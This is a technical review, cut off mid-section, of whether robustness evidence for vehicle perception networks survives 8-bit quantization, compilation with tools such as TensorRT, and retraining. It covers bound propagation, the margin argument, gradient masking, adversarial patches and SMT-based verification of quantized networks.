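# Whether robustness evidence for vehicle perception networks survives quantization, compilation and retraining

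## From the trained network to the one in the vehicle

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a description of a vehicle's surroundings. A classifier gives a whole image one label, such as the type of a traffic sign. A detector draws boxes around objects and labels each box, and a segmentation network labels every pixel. To choose a label, each network computes a score for every possible class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. A detector also outputs the coordinates of its boxes, which are continuous numbers without a margin, so any change in the computation can shift them slightly.

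A network is robust if small changes to its input, such as sensor noise, dirt on the lens or an attacker's pattern, don't change its decision. Developers usually test or prove robustness on the full-precision network that comes out of training, which uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. The vehicle runs a different version, because engineers convert the network to a smaller number format and compile it for a particular chip. They later replace it with a retrained network through software updates.

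### Three kinds of evidence

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, give the usual definition of robustness for a classifier. Take an image x* with the correct label l*, and a radius r. The network F is locally robust at x* if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x* by at most r:

F(x) = l* for every x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ r

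The definition covers only one image and its neighbours, so a different photograph of the same street needs its own evidence. Checking every neighbour is infeasible because there are too many. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and even if each could only rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, there would be 3 to the power of 150,528 images to check.

One kind of evidence is that attacks on the network have failed. An attack searches for a neighbour that gets the wrong label, usually guided by the gradient, which shows how the scores respond to a small change in each pixel. Finding one such neighbour disproves robustness, but failing to find one does not prove robustness, because a better attack may succeed.

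A robustness certificate is a proof, produced by a program called a verifier, that no perturbation within the stated limit changes the decision. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can also prove every true property. Exact methods are both, but Huang and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which in practice restricts these methods to small networks. Many verifiers are therefore sound but incomplete. Soundness holds only for the arithmetic a verifier models, which is usually real or floating-point.

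The remaining kind of evidence is a statistical estimate, in which a tester draws random perturbations and counts the failures. If 3,000 independent draws produce none, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of perturbations drawn in the same way cause a failure. This is useful for assessing robustness to noise, but it is weak evidence against an attacker, who looks for the rare perturbations that random sampling misses.

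Sampling needs only the network's outputs, so a tester can repeat it on the vehicle's own computer. A certificate is harder to redo because it is a proof about particular weights and arithmetic.

### Bound propagation

Sound but incomplete verifiers often work by bound propagation: they compute guaranteed lower and upper limits for every neuron, layer by layer, over a whole set of inputs. A toy network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the method. The input x is the brightness of a patch of the image, and the neurons are

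h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x + 0.1)

The score for "pedestrian" is h₂ and the score for "road" is h₁ + 0.4. The measured brightness is 0.5 and may vary by 0.1 either way, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, h₁ between 0 and 0.2, and h₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. The worst case combines the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁, which gives "pedestrian" a margin over "road" of 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.1. Because this margin is negative, the verifier reports that it found no proof.

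Yet the toy network is robust, because its true margin stays between 0.1 and 0.2. The simple intervals are too wide because they don't account for both neurons depending on the same x. The lowest h₂ occurs at x = 0.4 and the highest h₁ at x = 0.6, so the two can't occur together.

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use a representation that keeps this dependence. A zonotope describes every neuron as a linear expression in shared variables that range from −1 to 1. With x = 0.5 + 0.1e, the second neuron is exactly h₂ = 0.6 + 0.1e. The first neuron has a kink at x = 0.5, so the method encloses it between two parallel lines, which gives h₁ = 0.05 + 0.1e + 0.05k with a new variable k. In the margin the terms with e cancel:

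(0.6 + 0.1e) − (0.05 + 0.1e + 0.05k) − 0.4 = 0.15 − 0.05k

The result lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so it is positive and the certificate holds. The bounds are exact in this example, but in a deep network each kink loosens them somewhat, and tighter bounds take more computing time.

### Quantization

Suppose a carmaker has trained a pedestrian detector and holds a certificate for it. The first step towards the vehicle is quantization, which replaces the network's 32-bit numbers with low-bit integers, typically 8-bit. In *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, Nagel, Amjad and van Baalen (2021) call it one of the most effective ways to reduce a network's power consumption and delay, but note that it adds noise.

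The conversion divides a real number r by a scale s, rounds to the nearest integer, adds an offset z (the "zero point", the integer that stands for zero) and clamps the result to the range of the integer type. For signed 8-bit integers that is

q = clamp(round(r / s) + z, −128, 127)

and s × (q − z) gives back an approximate real number. Let the scale be 0.02 and the offset zero. A weight of 0.137 becomes 6.85 steps, which rounds to 7, and 7 steps are worth 0.14. A weight of 3.1 becomes 155 steps. The largest available integer is 127, so clamping brings the weight down to 2.54. Rounding shifts a number inside the range by half a step at most, here 0.01. Clamping has no such limit, and in this example it costs 0.56.

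Activations, the values that neurons pass on, go through the same conversion with their own scales. A quantized layer multiplies integer weights by integer activations, adds up the products, converts the sum to the scale of the layer's output, and then rounds and clamps again. If the weight of 7 steps multiplies an activation of 0.5, which is 50 steps at a scale of 0.01, the product is 350 units of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 each, or 0.07. At an output scale of 0.05, that is 1.4 steps, which rounds to 1 step, or 0.05. The full-precision network would have passed on 0.0685.

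The output of a quantized network is therefore constant almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. This hinders attacks as well as proofs, because the gradient of the rounding step is zero wherever it exists. In their search for counterexamples, Huang and colleagues work around this by keeping the rounded values but computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent. An attack without such a workaround may fail for lack of a gradient, and its failure is then very weak evidence of robustness.

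The formula also varies between tools. PyTorch, a common framework for training networks, usually stores weights as signed integers and the inputs and outputs of layers as unsigned integers with an offset. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for neural networks, uses no offset for its 8-bit integers, according to the vehicle edition of its developer guide (NVIDIA, 2026). It also rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2, whereas Huang and colleagues' encoding rounds 2.5 up to 3. Such ties are rare, but a proof about exact integers has to round them correctly.

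### Choosing the scales

Choosing a scale for the weights is simple because the developer knows all their values in advance. Activations depend on the input, so the developer runs the network on sample images, records the activations and derives the scales from them, a step known as calibration. NVIDIA's guide *Working with Quantized Types* describes this process for the company's now deprecated calibration functions. TensorRT builds a 32-bit engine, runs it on the calibration images and records a histogram for each set of activations. It then computes a table of scales from the histograms and uses the table to build the 8-bit engine. In newer versions, the developer calibrates the network before compiling it and stores the scales in the network file.

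According to *Working with Quantized Types*, about 500 images are enough for a network trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection. Texas Instruments' *TI TVM User's Guide* (2026), which documents a compiler for the company's automotive processors, recommends a representative set of typically 2 to 10 frames, and the default is 2.

There are several ways to compute a scale from the recorded values. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) describes three: cover the largest value seen, clamp a fixed percentage of the largest values, or pick the range that loses the least information by an entropy measure. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) also lists minimizing the mean squared error between the original and quantized values. All of them trade rounding errors against clamping errors. If nearly all activations lie below 2.54 but one reaches 25.4,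 covering the outlier requires a scale of 0.2, which allows rounding errors of up to 0.1. Clamping at 2.54 limits rounding errors to about 0.01 but reduces the outlier to 2.54.

The choice of calibration images deserves more attention in robustness work than it usually gets. An attacked image may push activations beyond the range seen in calibration, and the quantized network then clamps values that the full-precision network would have passed on. This clamping could weaken the attack or strengthen it. The quantization scales are also somewhat arbitrary. NVIDIA notes that calibrating on the same images in a different order can produce slightly different scales.

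Post-training quantization converts a finished network without training it again. According to Nagel and colleagues, this is enough in most cases to reach 8 bits with close to floating-point accuracy. But accuracy is an average over ordinary test images, so two networks can have the same accuracy and still differ in their margins or fail on different images.

Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. It needs labelled data and more time, but makes formats below 8 bits practical. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017), an early paper on the method, describes tracking the range of each activation as a moving average over thousands of training steps. Activations stay unquantized for the first 50 thousand to 2 million steps, until the ranges settle. Because this training changes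 the weights, a certificate obtained before it does not apply to the network in the product.

### Compilation

A deep-learning compiler then turns the quantized network into a compiled engine, an executable for particular hardware. TensorRT, one such compiler, removes computations that don't affect any output, computes constants in advance, and reorders and combines the remaining operations.

Operator fusion combines operations, such as a convolution (the basic filtering step of an image network) and the max(0, ·) function after it, into a single kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator. This saves a kernel launch, which takes 5 to 15 microseconds, and avoids writing the intermediate result to memory and reading it back. Fusion can also merge two layers algebraically. Batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of a layer, is a fixed linear operation after training, so a tool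 can fold it into the weights of the layer before it.

These steps preserve the function in exact arithmetic but can change it on a real chip. NVIDIA gives the example of rewriting a × s + b × s as (a + b) × s, which is valid algebra but can alter the last digits because floating-point results depend on the order of operations. The company tells users not to expect bit-for-bit identical results.

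Two TensorRT builds of the same network can produce slightly different outputs because they may use different kernels. TensorRT has several kernels for each layer, times them on the actual hardware and keeps the fastest. When kernels have similar speeds, other work on the chip or a change in clock speed can affect which one it picks. Developers can prevent this by reusing a stored record of the timings. Once built, an engine gives the same output for the same input in the same environment, apart from a few special layers. However, the result for an image can still depend on which other images the engine processes with it.

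Texas Instruments' compiler splits the network instead. Layers that the company's deep-learning library supports run as optimized fixed-point code, and the compiler generates separate code for the rest. Texas Instruments strongly recommends first running the original model on a desktop computer and saving its output to compare with the device's output later. This comparison catches gross errors, but it covers only the inputs tested.

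In the release notes for the vehicle edition of TensorRT, NVIDIA (2026) reports a known issue with some object detectors, where part of their output falls below a similarity of 0.95 with the reference output. The affected outputs come from the step that picks the best-scoring candidates, where a tiny numerical difference between two close scores can change which detections the network selects. The detections with the highest confidence remain accurate, but this is less reassuring for pedestrians who are far away or half hidden, because they tend to get lower scores than those in plain view.

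### Number formats in current vehicles

Automotive chips commonly use 8-bit integers because they are faster to process. Tesla's 2019 Full Self-Driving chip multiplies 8-bit integers and adds up the products in 32 bits, and WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla’s Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* reports that Tesla quantizes its networks before sending them to customers. Texas Instruments' compiler offers 8, 16 and 32 bits, with 8 as the default. A reply on the company's support forum, *TIDL quantization about numParamBits and numFeatureBits*, gives the speed of the TDA4VM processor as 8 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 2 trillion at 16.

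NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor, a current computer for automated driving, supports 8-bit integers and floating-point formats from 32 bits down to 4. NVIDIA rates it at up to 1,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit integers and twice as many with 4-bit floating-point numbers. The software layer that runs safety-critical networks on Thor now also accepts 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, except for a network's inputs and outputs.

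The values in small floating-point formats are closer together near zero and further apart away from it. In the 4-bit format, the only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Because there are so few, NVIDIA's scheme gives every block of 16 numbers its own scale. For activations, the chip computes that scale from the largest number in the block while the network is running, so a perturbation that alters this number can change how the other 15 are rounded. Huang and colleagues' method treats the scales as fixed in advance, which is correct for ordinary 8-bit networks but not for this format.

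### The update and the question

The network changes after the vehicle leaves the factory. Customer vehicles send back images, often of situations that the network handled badly. Staff select and label them, developers retrain the network, and the manufacturer distributes the new version over the air, under rules such as UN Regulation 156 on software updates. The new weights go through the whole chain again, with new quantization scales and possibly different kernels.

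The engine can change even when the weights stay the same. NVIDIA requires customers to rebuild all their safety engines when they move to the current version of its safety software. That version also drops support for a separate accelerator, so networks that ran on it must move to the graphics processor or stay on the old software.

Let f be the full-precision network and d the deployed network, meaning the computation that runs in the vehicle, including its number formats, order of operations and hardware. The evidence shows that f gives the label l* to every image within radius r of x*. Safety on the road depends on the same being true of d and, after an update, of its successor d′. These are different functions from f, so applying the result to them requires a further argument. That argument has to account for the deviation, which is the difference between the outputs of two versions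 on the same input. Debbas and colleagues stress that bounding the deviation is a separate problem from verifying robustness to perturbations.

In the toy network, whether the certified decision survives rounding depends on the step size. If the chip rounds the outputs of the two neurons to multiples of 0.02, each moves by at most 0.01, and the margin, which was at least 0.1, stays at 0.08 or more, so the decision does not change. With steps of 0.2, the margin can move by as much as 0.2. At a brightness of 0.56, h₁ rounds from 0.12 to 0.2 and h₂ from 0.66 to 0.6, and "pedestrian" and "road" tie at 0.6. The certificate is correct for the full-precision network but does not hold for this rounded one.

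Researchers, manufacturers and regulators have answered the question in different ways. Some argue that a large enough margin absorbs the deviation. Others doubt that the evidence transfers, so they verify the quantized network itself or train a network whose quantized form is easy to certify. Still others prove a bound on the change between two versions, or reuse parts of an old proof after retraining. Regulators rely mainly on the update process, with its records, tests and approvals. Proponents of these approaches disagree on how much harm rounding errors and compilers can do, whether an attacker could prepare a network that carries out an attack only once deployed, and how retraining changes the output for individual inputs, especially if someone has tampered with the fleet data.

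## The case that robustness carries over

If the full-precision network has a wide margin and the deployed network stays close to it, the original robustness certificate still holds, and the developer doesn't need a separate proof for integer arithmetic. This approach takes the least work because it reuses evidence the developer already has.

### The margin argument

Suppose a verifier has proved that the correct class leads every other class by at least m over the whole perturbation set. Let d be the largest deviation of any single score anywhere in that set (from here on, d is this number and not the deployed network). In the worst case, the correct class loses d while its closest rival gains d, so the deployed network's margin is at least

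m − 2d

If m exceeds 2d, the deployed network makes the same decision for every image in the set.

In an example where the margin m is 0.30, the scores at the weakest point of the set are 0.62 for "pedestrian" and 0.32 for "road". If the deviation d is 0.04, the scores can move to 0.58 and 0.36 at worst, which leaves a margin of 0.22. If d is 0.18, they can move to 0.44 and 0.50, which puts "road" ahead. The two scores may shift by less or in the same direction, so this won't necessarily happen, but the certificate no longer rules it out. With a margin of 0.30, "pedestrian" is certain to keep the higher score for any d below 0.15.

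A large deviation may shrink the certified radius without reducing it to zero. Suppose the margin is 0.60 on the original image and drops by 0.15 for each brightness level the pixels are allowed to change. The full-precision network is then robust up to 3 levels, where the margin is 0.15. If the deviation d is 0.04, the argument requires a margin above 0.08, so the results for all 3 levels carry over. If d is 0.18, it requires a margin above 0.36, so only the result for 1 level, where the margin is 0.45, carries over.

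To use this argument, the developer has to know the margin m. A certificate that only labels the network robust shows that the margin is positive, which is not enough once there is any deviation. Bound propagation already computes a lower bound on the margin, so the developer only has to save it, although this bound can be slightly wrong if the verification doesn't account for rounding errors in its own calculations. A detector's box coordinates have no margin, so the developer has to set a tolerance for them, such as a few pixels, and show that the deviation stays within it.

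### Floating-point errors and 8-bit rounding

The size of d depends mostly on whether the deployed network still uses floating-point numbers. A 32-bit floating-point addition rounds its result with a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. A sum of n terms takes n − 1 additions, and their errors can accumulate. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, a protocol for checking that a remote computer really ran the agreed network, give the standard bound:

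|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 1,000 terms, γ is about 0.00006, so the error is at most about 0.006% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. This bound holds for any order of addition, so the results from two compilers that order the terms differently can differ by at most twice that amount. If the rounding errors behave like random numbers, a tighter bound of about 0.0008% holds with more than 99.9% confidence.

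An 8-bit layer adds up its products exactly, because they are integers. Its error comes from rounding the weights and activations beforehand. At the largest value, 127 steps, a rounding error of half a step is 0.4%. The product of two such numbers can be off by 0.8%, and so can a sum of 1,000 such products if all the errors are in the same direction. That is about 130 times the floating-point bound. The relative error can be even larger for smaller numbers, because half a step is a larger share of them.

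Detectors show a similar contrast. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, compiled five sizes of the fast detector YOLO12 with TensorRT and measured their average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and places objects. The 16-bit floating-point engines lost at most 0.04 points compared with the 32-bit ones. The 8-bit engines lost 2.7 to 7.2 points, and the smallest detector lost the most.

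The margin argument is fairly strong for a network that stays in floating point. Yao and colleagues let an attacker choose the floating-point error of every operation, within the bound, to push the network towards another class. On ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, none of 2,500 attempts on 500 images succeeded, even with the worst-case bound. On average, the attempts closed about 30% of the gap between the scores of the predicted class and the target class. On the language model BERT-large, worst-case errors changed the label in 15% to 59% of attempts, depending on how far behind the target class had started, but no attempts succeeded under the tighter random-error bound.

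Real errors are much smaller than these. Yao and colleagues found that results typically differed by one to ten millionths between graphics processors, and that the differences did not grow steadily from layer to layer. However, they used ordinary images. An image at the edge of its perturbation set may have a much smaller gap, so an error that would close 30% of an ordinary image's gap could change the label of the image at the edge.

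### Attacks on 8-bit networks

Several studies found that attacks succeed no more often on 8-bit networks than on full-precision ones, and some found that they succeed less often. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) ran ten attacks on three small image networks for microcontrollers. One network sorts the tiny images of the standard CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, one detects whether a person is present, and one recognizes coffee plant diseases. Costa and Pinto quantized each trained network to 16 and 8 bits. Where they could, they made the attacks strong enough to push the full-precision network's accuracy below chance, then used the same settings on the quantized versions.

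They attacked the 8-bit networks directly and with images made to fool the full-precision network. Attacks that need exact gradients could be used only in the second way. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 under five of the attacks. Without an attack, the full-precision network scored 88.3% and the 8-bit network 87.5%.

| Attack | Full-precision network | 8-bit network, direct attack | 8-bit network, images from the full-precision network |
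|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

Costa and Pinto conclude that 8-bit networks are generally more robust than unquantized ones. Even the Boundary attack, which fooled both versions, had to change images about seven times as much to fool the 8-bit one. They infer that quantization moves the decision boundary, where the label changes, further from the average image. But this attack starts from a large perturbation and gradually shrinks it, so the larger change could also mean that rounding hindered the shrinking.

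The last column fits the margin argument well. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so its images lie just beyond the full-precision network's boundary. A small deviation is enough to undo the attack. AutoAttack changed the images about twice as much, and nearly all of its successes carried over. Likewise, a correctly classified image just inside the boundary can easily end up on the wrong side after quantization, while one further inside is safer.

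Defences seem to carry over too. Costa and Pinto retrained the networks with four defences and then quantized them. They counted a defence as successful if the attack reduced accuracy by less than 20 percentage points. Every defence that succeeded on a full-precision network also succeeded on its quantized version.

In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025), an attack lowered the accuracy of a network trained on attacked images by 3.7 points before post-training quantization and by 2.4 points after it. The result looks less favourable when measured by accuracy under attack, which fell from 74.5% to 62.9% after quantization. Most of that loss is unrelated to the attack, because quantization also lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 78.3% to 65.3%, far more than 8-bit conversion usually does.

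### Attacks that fail for lack of a gradient

One objection to many of these results is that the attack was weak. A quantized network's output changes in steps, so an attack may fail only because it has no gradient to follow. This effect, called gradient masking, makes a network look robust without moving its decision boundary.

The ZOO attack, for example, estimates the gradient by changing a pixel slightly and comparing the scores before and after. If the change is too small to reach the next 8-bit step, the scores stay the same and the estimate is zero. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, the attack left the images unmodified, so the 87.5% accuracy in the table is the network's normal accuracy. In Costa and Pinto's own gradient estimates, 88% of the entries were zero for the 8-bit network, compared with 70% for the full-precision one.

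The Square attack doesn't use gradients. It tries random squares and keeps those that move the network's scores closer to an error, but the 8-bit network's scores change in steps, so many squares make no measurable difference. Run directly on the 8-bit network, the attack left accuracy at 82.3%, while images it had generated using only the full-precision network lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy to 29.9%. Costa and Pinto point out this gap themselves and attribute it to gradient masking, which weakens their conclusion that 8-bit networks are more robust.

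Researchers had seen the same pattern years earlier. In 2018, some proposed rounding activations as a defence. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) re-examined one such network with 2-bit activations, which kept 71.0% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of it but only 61.6% against one without. More knowledge should help an attacker, so the higher accuracy against the informed attacker was a sign of gradient masking. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) traced the effect to the activations, because networks with only their weights quantized showed no apparent gain in robustness.

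Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied the extreme case of binary networks, whose weights are all −1 or 1. A standard gradient attack reduced a full-precision ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy but left a binary version at 27%. They found that the gradient vanished partly because the binary network's class scores were too far apart. Attacks usually follow the gradient of a loss computed from probabilities. If the scores of two classes differ by 20, the lower-scoring class has a probability of about 2 in a billion, and the gradient shrinks in proportion. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the higher-scoring class rounds to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero.

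They multiplied all scores by one positive number before computing the loss. Multiplying by 0.1, for instance, turns the difference of 20 into 2 and raises the losing class's probability to 12%. The order of the scores stays the same, so the network's decisions do too, but the attack now has a usable gradient. With the factor chosen automatically, the attack reduced the binary network's accuracy from 27% to 0%. Some of the robustness gained from training on attacked images survived. Under the improved attacks, a full-precision network trained this way kept about 47% accuracy and the binary ones kept 39% to 42%.

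Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence for 8-bit networks in *Breaking TinyML*, using the same benchmark as Costa and Pinto. To avoid taking gradients through the 8-bit network's rounding steps, they fed it 50,000 images, trained a full-precision copy on the labels it returned, and attacked the copy. The copy agreed with the original on about 83% of images. With each pixel changed by at most 8 of 255 levels, the attack cut the 8-bit network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 38.0%. The same method cut the full-precision network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%.

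Huckelberry and colleagues argue that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, because earlier attacks work better than theirs on full-precision networks. Their numbers fit a simpler explanation, that full-precision and 8-bit networks are about equally vulnerable and the earlier attacks were poorly suited to the 8-bit ones.

*AERIAL* (2026) found an even closer match between 8-bit and full-precision versions of networks that classify recordings of brain activity. Direct attacks left the 8-bit network with 22.6% accuracy and the full-precision one with 22.8%. Attacks made on either version worked almost equally well on the other. These networks are very different from a vehicle's, but the test is a good one because it would have exposed gradient masking.

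This evidence supports the view that robustness carries over, since quantization neither adds nor removes much of it, and undermines the claim that 8-bit networks are more robust. It doesn't show that individual decisions stay the same. *AERIAL* also compared a simulated 8-bit network with the TensorRT engine on an actual device. Their accuracies under attack were 27.6% and 27.8%, but their predictions differed on about 2% of the attacked inputs.

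### Adversarial patches

Printing a conspicuous patch and sticking it on a sign or vehicle is a more practical attack on a road than changing every pixel slightly. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made patches for 32-bit classifiers and tried them on quantized versions. On ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 network, the success rate fell only from 87.2% to 83.7% at 8 bits and was still 74.2% at 2 bits. They attribute this to the strong activations that a patch causes, which coarse rounding does not remove.

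The drop was larger on ImageNet, whose images are more detailed. The success rate of patches for the classifier Inception-v3 fell from 89.1% at 32 bits to 60.1% at 8 bits, and that of patches for the transformer network Swin-S fell from 91.8% to 62.1%. So the 32-bit and 8-bit versions reacted differently to a substantial share of the patches. The attacker had designed the patches for the 32-bit versions, so the drop doesn't show that the 8-bit networks resist patches better.

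All of these networks are classifiers. *PatchBlock* (2026) includes a patch designed against YOLO detectors and runs the detectors on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, but it is about a defence against patches, not the effect of quantization. There seem to be no tests that attack the same detector with patches before and after quantization, a notable gap because vehicles rely heavily on detectors.

### Deviation beyond the test images

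Another objection is that testing can underestimate d. Developers usually measure d by running both versions on test images and recording the largest difference, and consistency tests of compiled engines do the same. But the argument needs the largest difference anywhere in the perturbation set, and the measured maximum can be smaller than that but not larger.

Suppose the largest deviation on 10,000 ordinary images is 0.04. The margin is 0.30, so the developer concludes that the certificate carries over. But clamping moves a score by 0.18 on a perturbed image. The conclusion is wrong, even though the measurement was accurate for all 10,000 images.

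*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026), a study of perception for robots, provides evidence that deviation depends on the input in this way. The study reduced the weights of image classifiers to 4 bits. DeiT-Small, a transformer network, lost 0.9 percentage points on clean ImageNet images, from 79.9% to 78.9%. It lost 5.6 points on images with severely altered contrast, from 39.5% to 33.8%, and 4.3 points on images with random noise. A developer who tested only clean images would have underestimated these larger losses several times over. ResNet-50 lost 0.15 points in the comparable test, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, which suggests that the tool left most of it unquantized.

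At 8 bits, the effect is smaller and less consistent. Karimov and colleagues added noise and blur to the test images and measured what share of its clean-image score each detector lost. Under light noise, the 8-bit engine lost a larger share than the 32-bit engine at all five detector sizes. The second-largest detector lost 18.4% at 8 bits and 12.0% at 32 bits. Under blur, the two engines lost similar shares, except for the largest detector, which lost more at 8 bits.

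Karimov and colleagues also tried calibrating on a mixture of clean and degraded images, which should reduce clamping. This made little difference in most cases, but for the largest detector it cut the loss under stronger noise from 34.7% to 28.1%. Better calibration images may therefore help, though not reliably.

Noise and poor contrast change an image far more than the perturbations that certificates usually cover, so these experiments show that clean images are a poor guide to the deviation elsewhere, but they don't show how large it gets within a certified radius. A tester can search for large deviations there by sampling the perturbation set or, better, by running an attack that tries to maximize the difference between the two versions. If the search finds a deviation of 0.15 or more, a margin of 0.30 is no longer enough for the argument. If it finds no deviation that large, one may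 still exist, and the search can fail for lack of a gradient. To complete the argument, the developer needs to compute, from the two networks, an upper bound on d that holds for the entire set.

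## The case for verifying the quantized network itself

Some researchers verify the quantized network directly. Their proofs account for its rounding and clamping exactly, so they need neither a certificate for the full-precision network nor a bound on how far quantization shifts the scores. They argue that direct verification is necessary because a network can be robust in one number format and not in another.

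### Robustness at different bit widths

A network that is robust at both 6 and 10 bits is not necessarily robust at 8. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed this in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* with a tiny network that assigns its input a to class A if a is below a threshold and to class B if a is above it. The network computes the threshold itself by starting with 1/2, multiplying by 3/2, subtracting the result from 1, multiplying by 3/2 again and then multiplying by 8. In exact arithmetic, the threshold is 3.

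A quantized version cuts off every intermediate result after a fixed number of binary digits. With one digit after the point, only multiples of 1/2 are available, so 3/4 becomes 1/2.

| Binary digits after the point | First multiplication | Subtraction | Second multiplication | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |

Suppose a is 1.5 and may vary by 1 either way, so it can reach 2.5. With three digits or one digit, the threshold stays above 2.5 and the network always chooses class A. With two digits, the threshold is 2, and the network chooses class B for an input of 2.5. The network is therefore robust at the highest and lowest precision but not at the one in between, even though all three versions have the same weights. Rounding to the nearest value can have the same effect.

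Giacobbe and colleagues then tested a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They allowed each pixel to change by 1 or 2 of 255 levels and computed the exact verdict for 244 images at each bit width. The table shows how often this verdict differed from the one for the full-precision network.

| Bits | Robust only at full precision | Robust only when quantized |
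|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At 8 bits, the full-precision verdict was wrong for about 1 image in 30. At 6 bits it was wrong for 25% of images, but the 6-bit network probably misclassified most of these even without any perturbation, since it classified only 73.4% of the unmodified images correctly, compared with 94.7% at full precision. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed those errors. But some images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable to attack at 9 and 10 bits, as in the tiny network.

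These results show that a verdict of "robust" alone can't be carried over to the quantized network, but they don't contradict the margin argument. In the tiny network, the exact margin at an input of 2.5 is 0.5, but with two digits the threshold deviates by 1, so the argument would not have applied.

### Encoding the network as a logical formula

Giacobbe and colleagues got exact verdicts by using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Their formula is true when every pixel is within the allowed radius, every neuron follows the rules of integer arithmetic, and some wrong class scores higher than the right one. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, the pixel values form a successful attack. If it proves that there are none, the network is robust within that radius.

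The formula represents every number as a fixed-length string of bits and describes what the chip does with it. After adding up its products, a neuron shifts the sum right by F bits, which divides it by 2^F and drops the remainder. It then adds a constant and clamps the result between zero and a maximum.

The solver's speed depends heavily on how the additions are grouped in the formula. A chip usually adds the products one after another. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into two halves, split each half again, and so on, which gives the same total. With the usual order, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image at 6 bits and finished nothing within 16 hours at higher bit widths. With the split sum, the median was 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

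This network had 890 neurons, but 784 of them were input pixels, so only 106 computed anything. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits, they proved 99% of the tested images robust, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every attempt ran out of time.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made the method much faster. They first run bound propagation to find the range of every neuron. If a sum can never be negative, for instance, the formula doesn't need the lower clamp. They also use the ranges to work out how few bits each variable needs. Finally, they reuse multiplications. Once the formula contains 3x, shifting it one bit to the left gives 6x.

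Removing unnecessary clamps helped most. With all three improvements, the solver solved 318 of 391 MNIST cases at 6 bits. Leaving out the clamp removal reduced that to 88, while leaving out either of the other two steps reduced it by only two or three. The median time for a solved case fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. The share of cases solved rose from 93% to 100% at a radius of 1 level, and from 1% to 56% at a radius of 4 levels.

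### How hard the problem is

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. For ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, verification is NP-complete, which roughly means that a proposed solution is quick to check but may take extremely long to find. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are much harder than NP-complete ones.

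The result has limited relevance to 8-bit perception networks. Henzinger and colleagues point out that it assumes a richer language for stating properties than robustness usually requires. The proof also uses numbers with exponentially many bits. With 8-bit numbers, a proposed attack can be checked by running the network once, so the search for an attack is still in NP.

The solvers are also slow for a more practical reason. An ordinary ReLU, max(0, ·), has two straight pieces, which linear programming handles well, but a quantized neuron's output is a staircase with up to 256 steps at 8 bits.

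### One neuron as integer constraints

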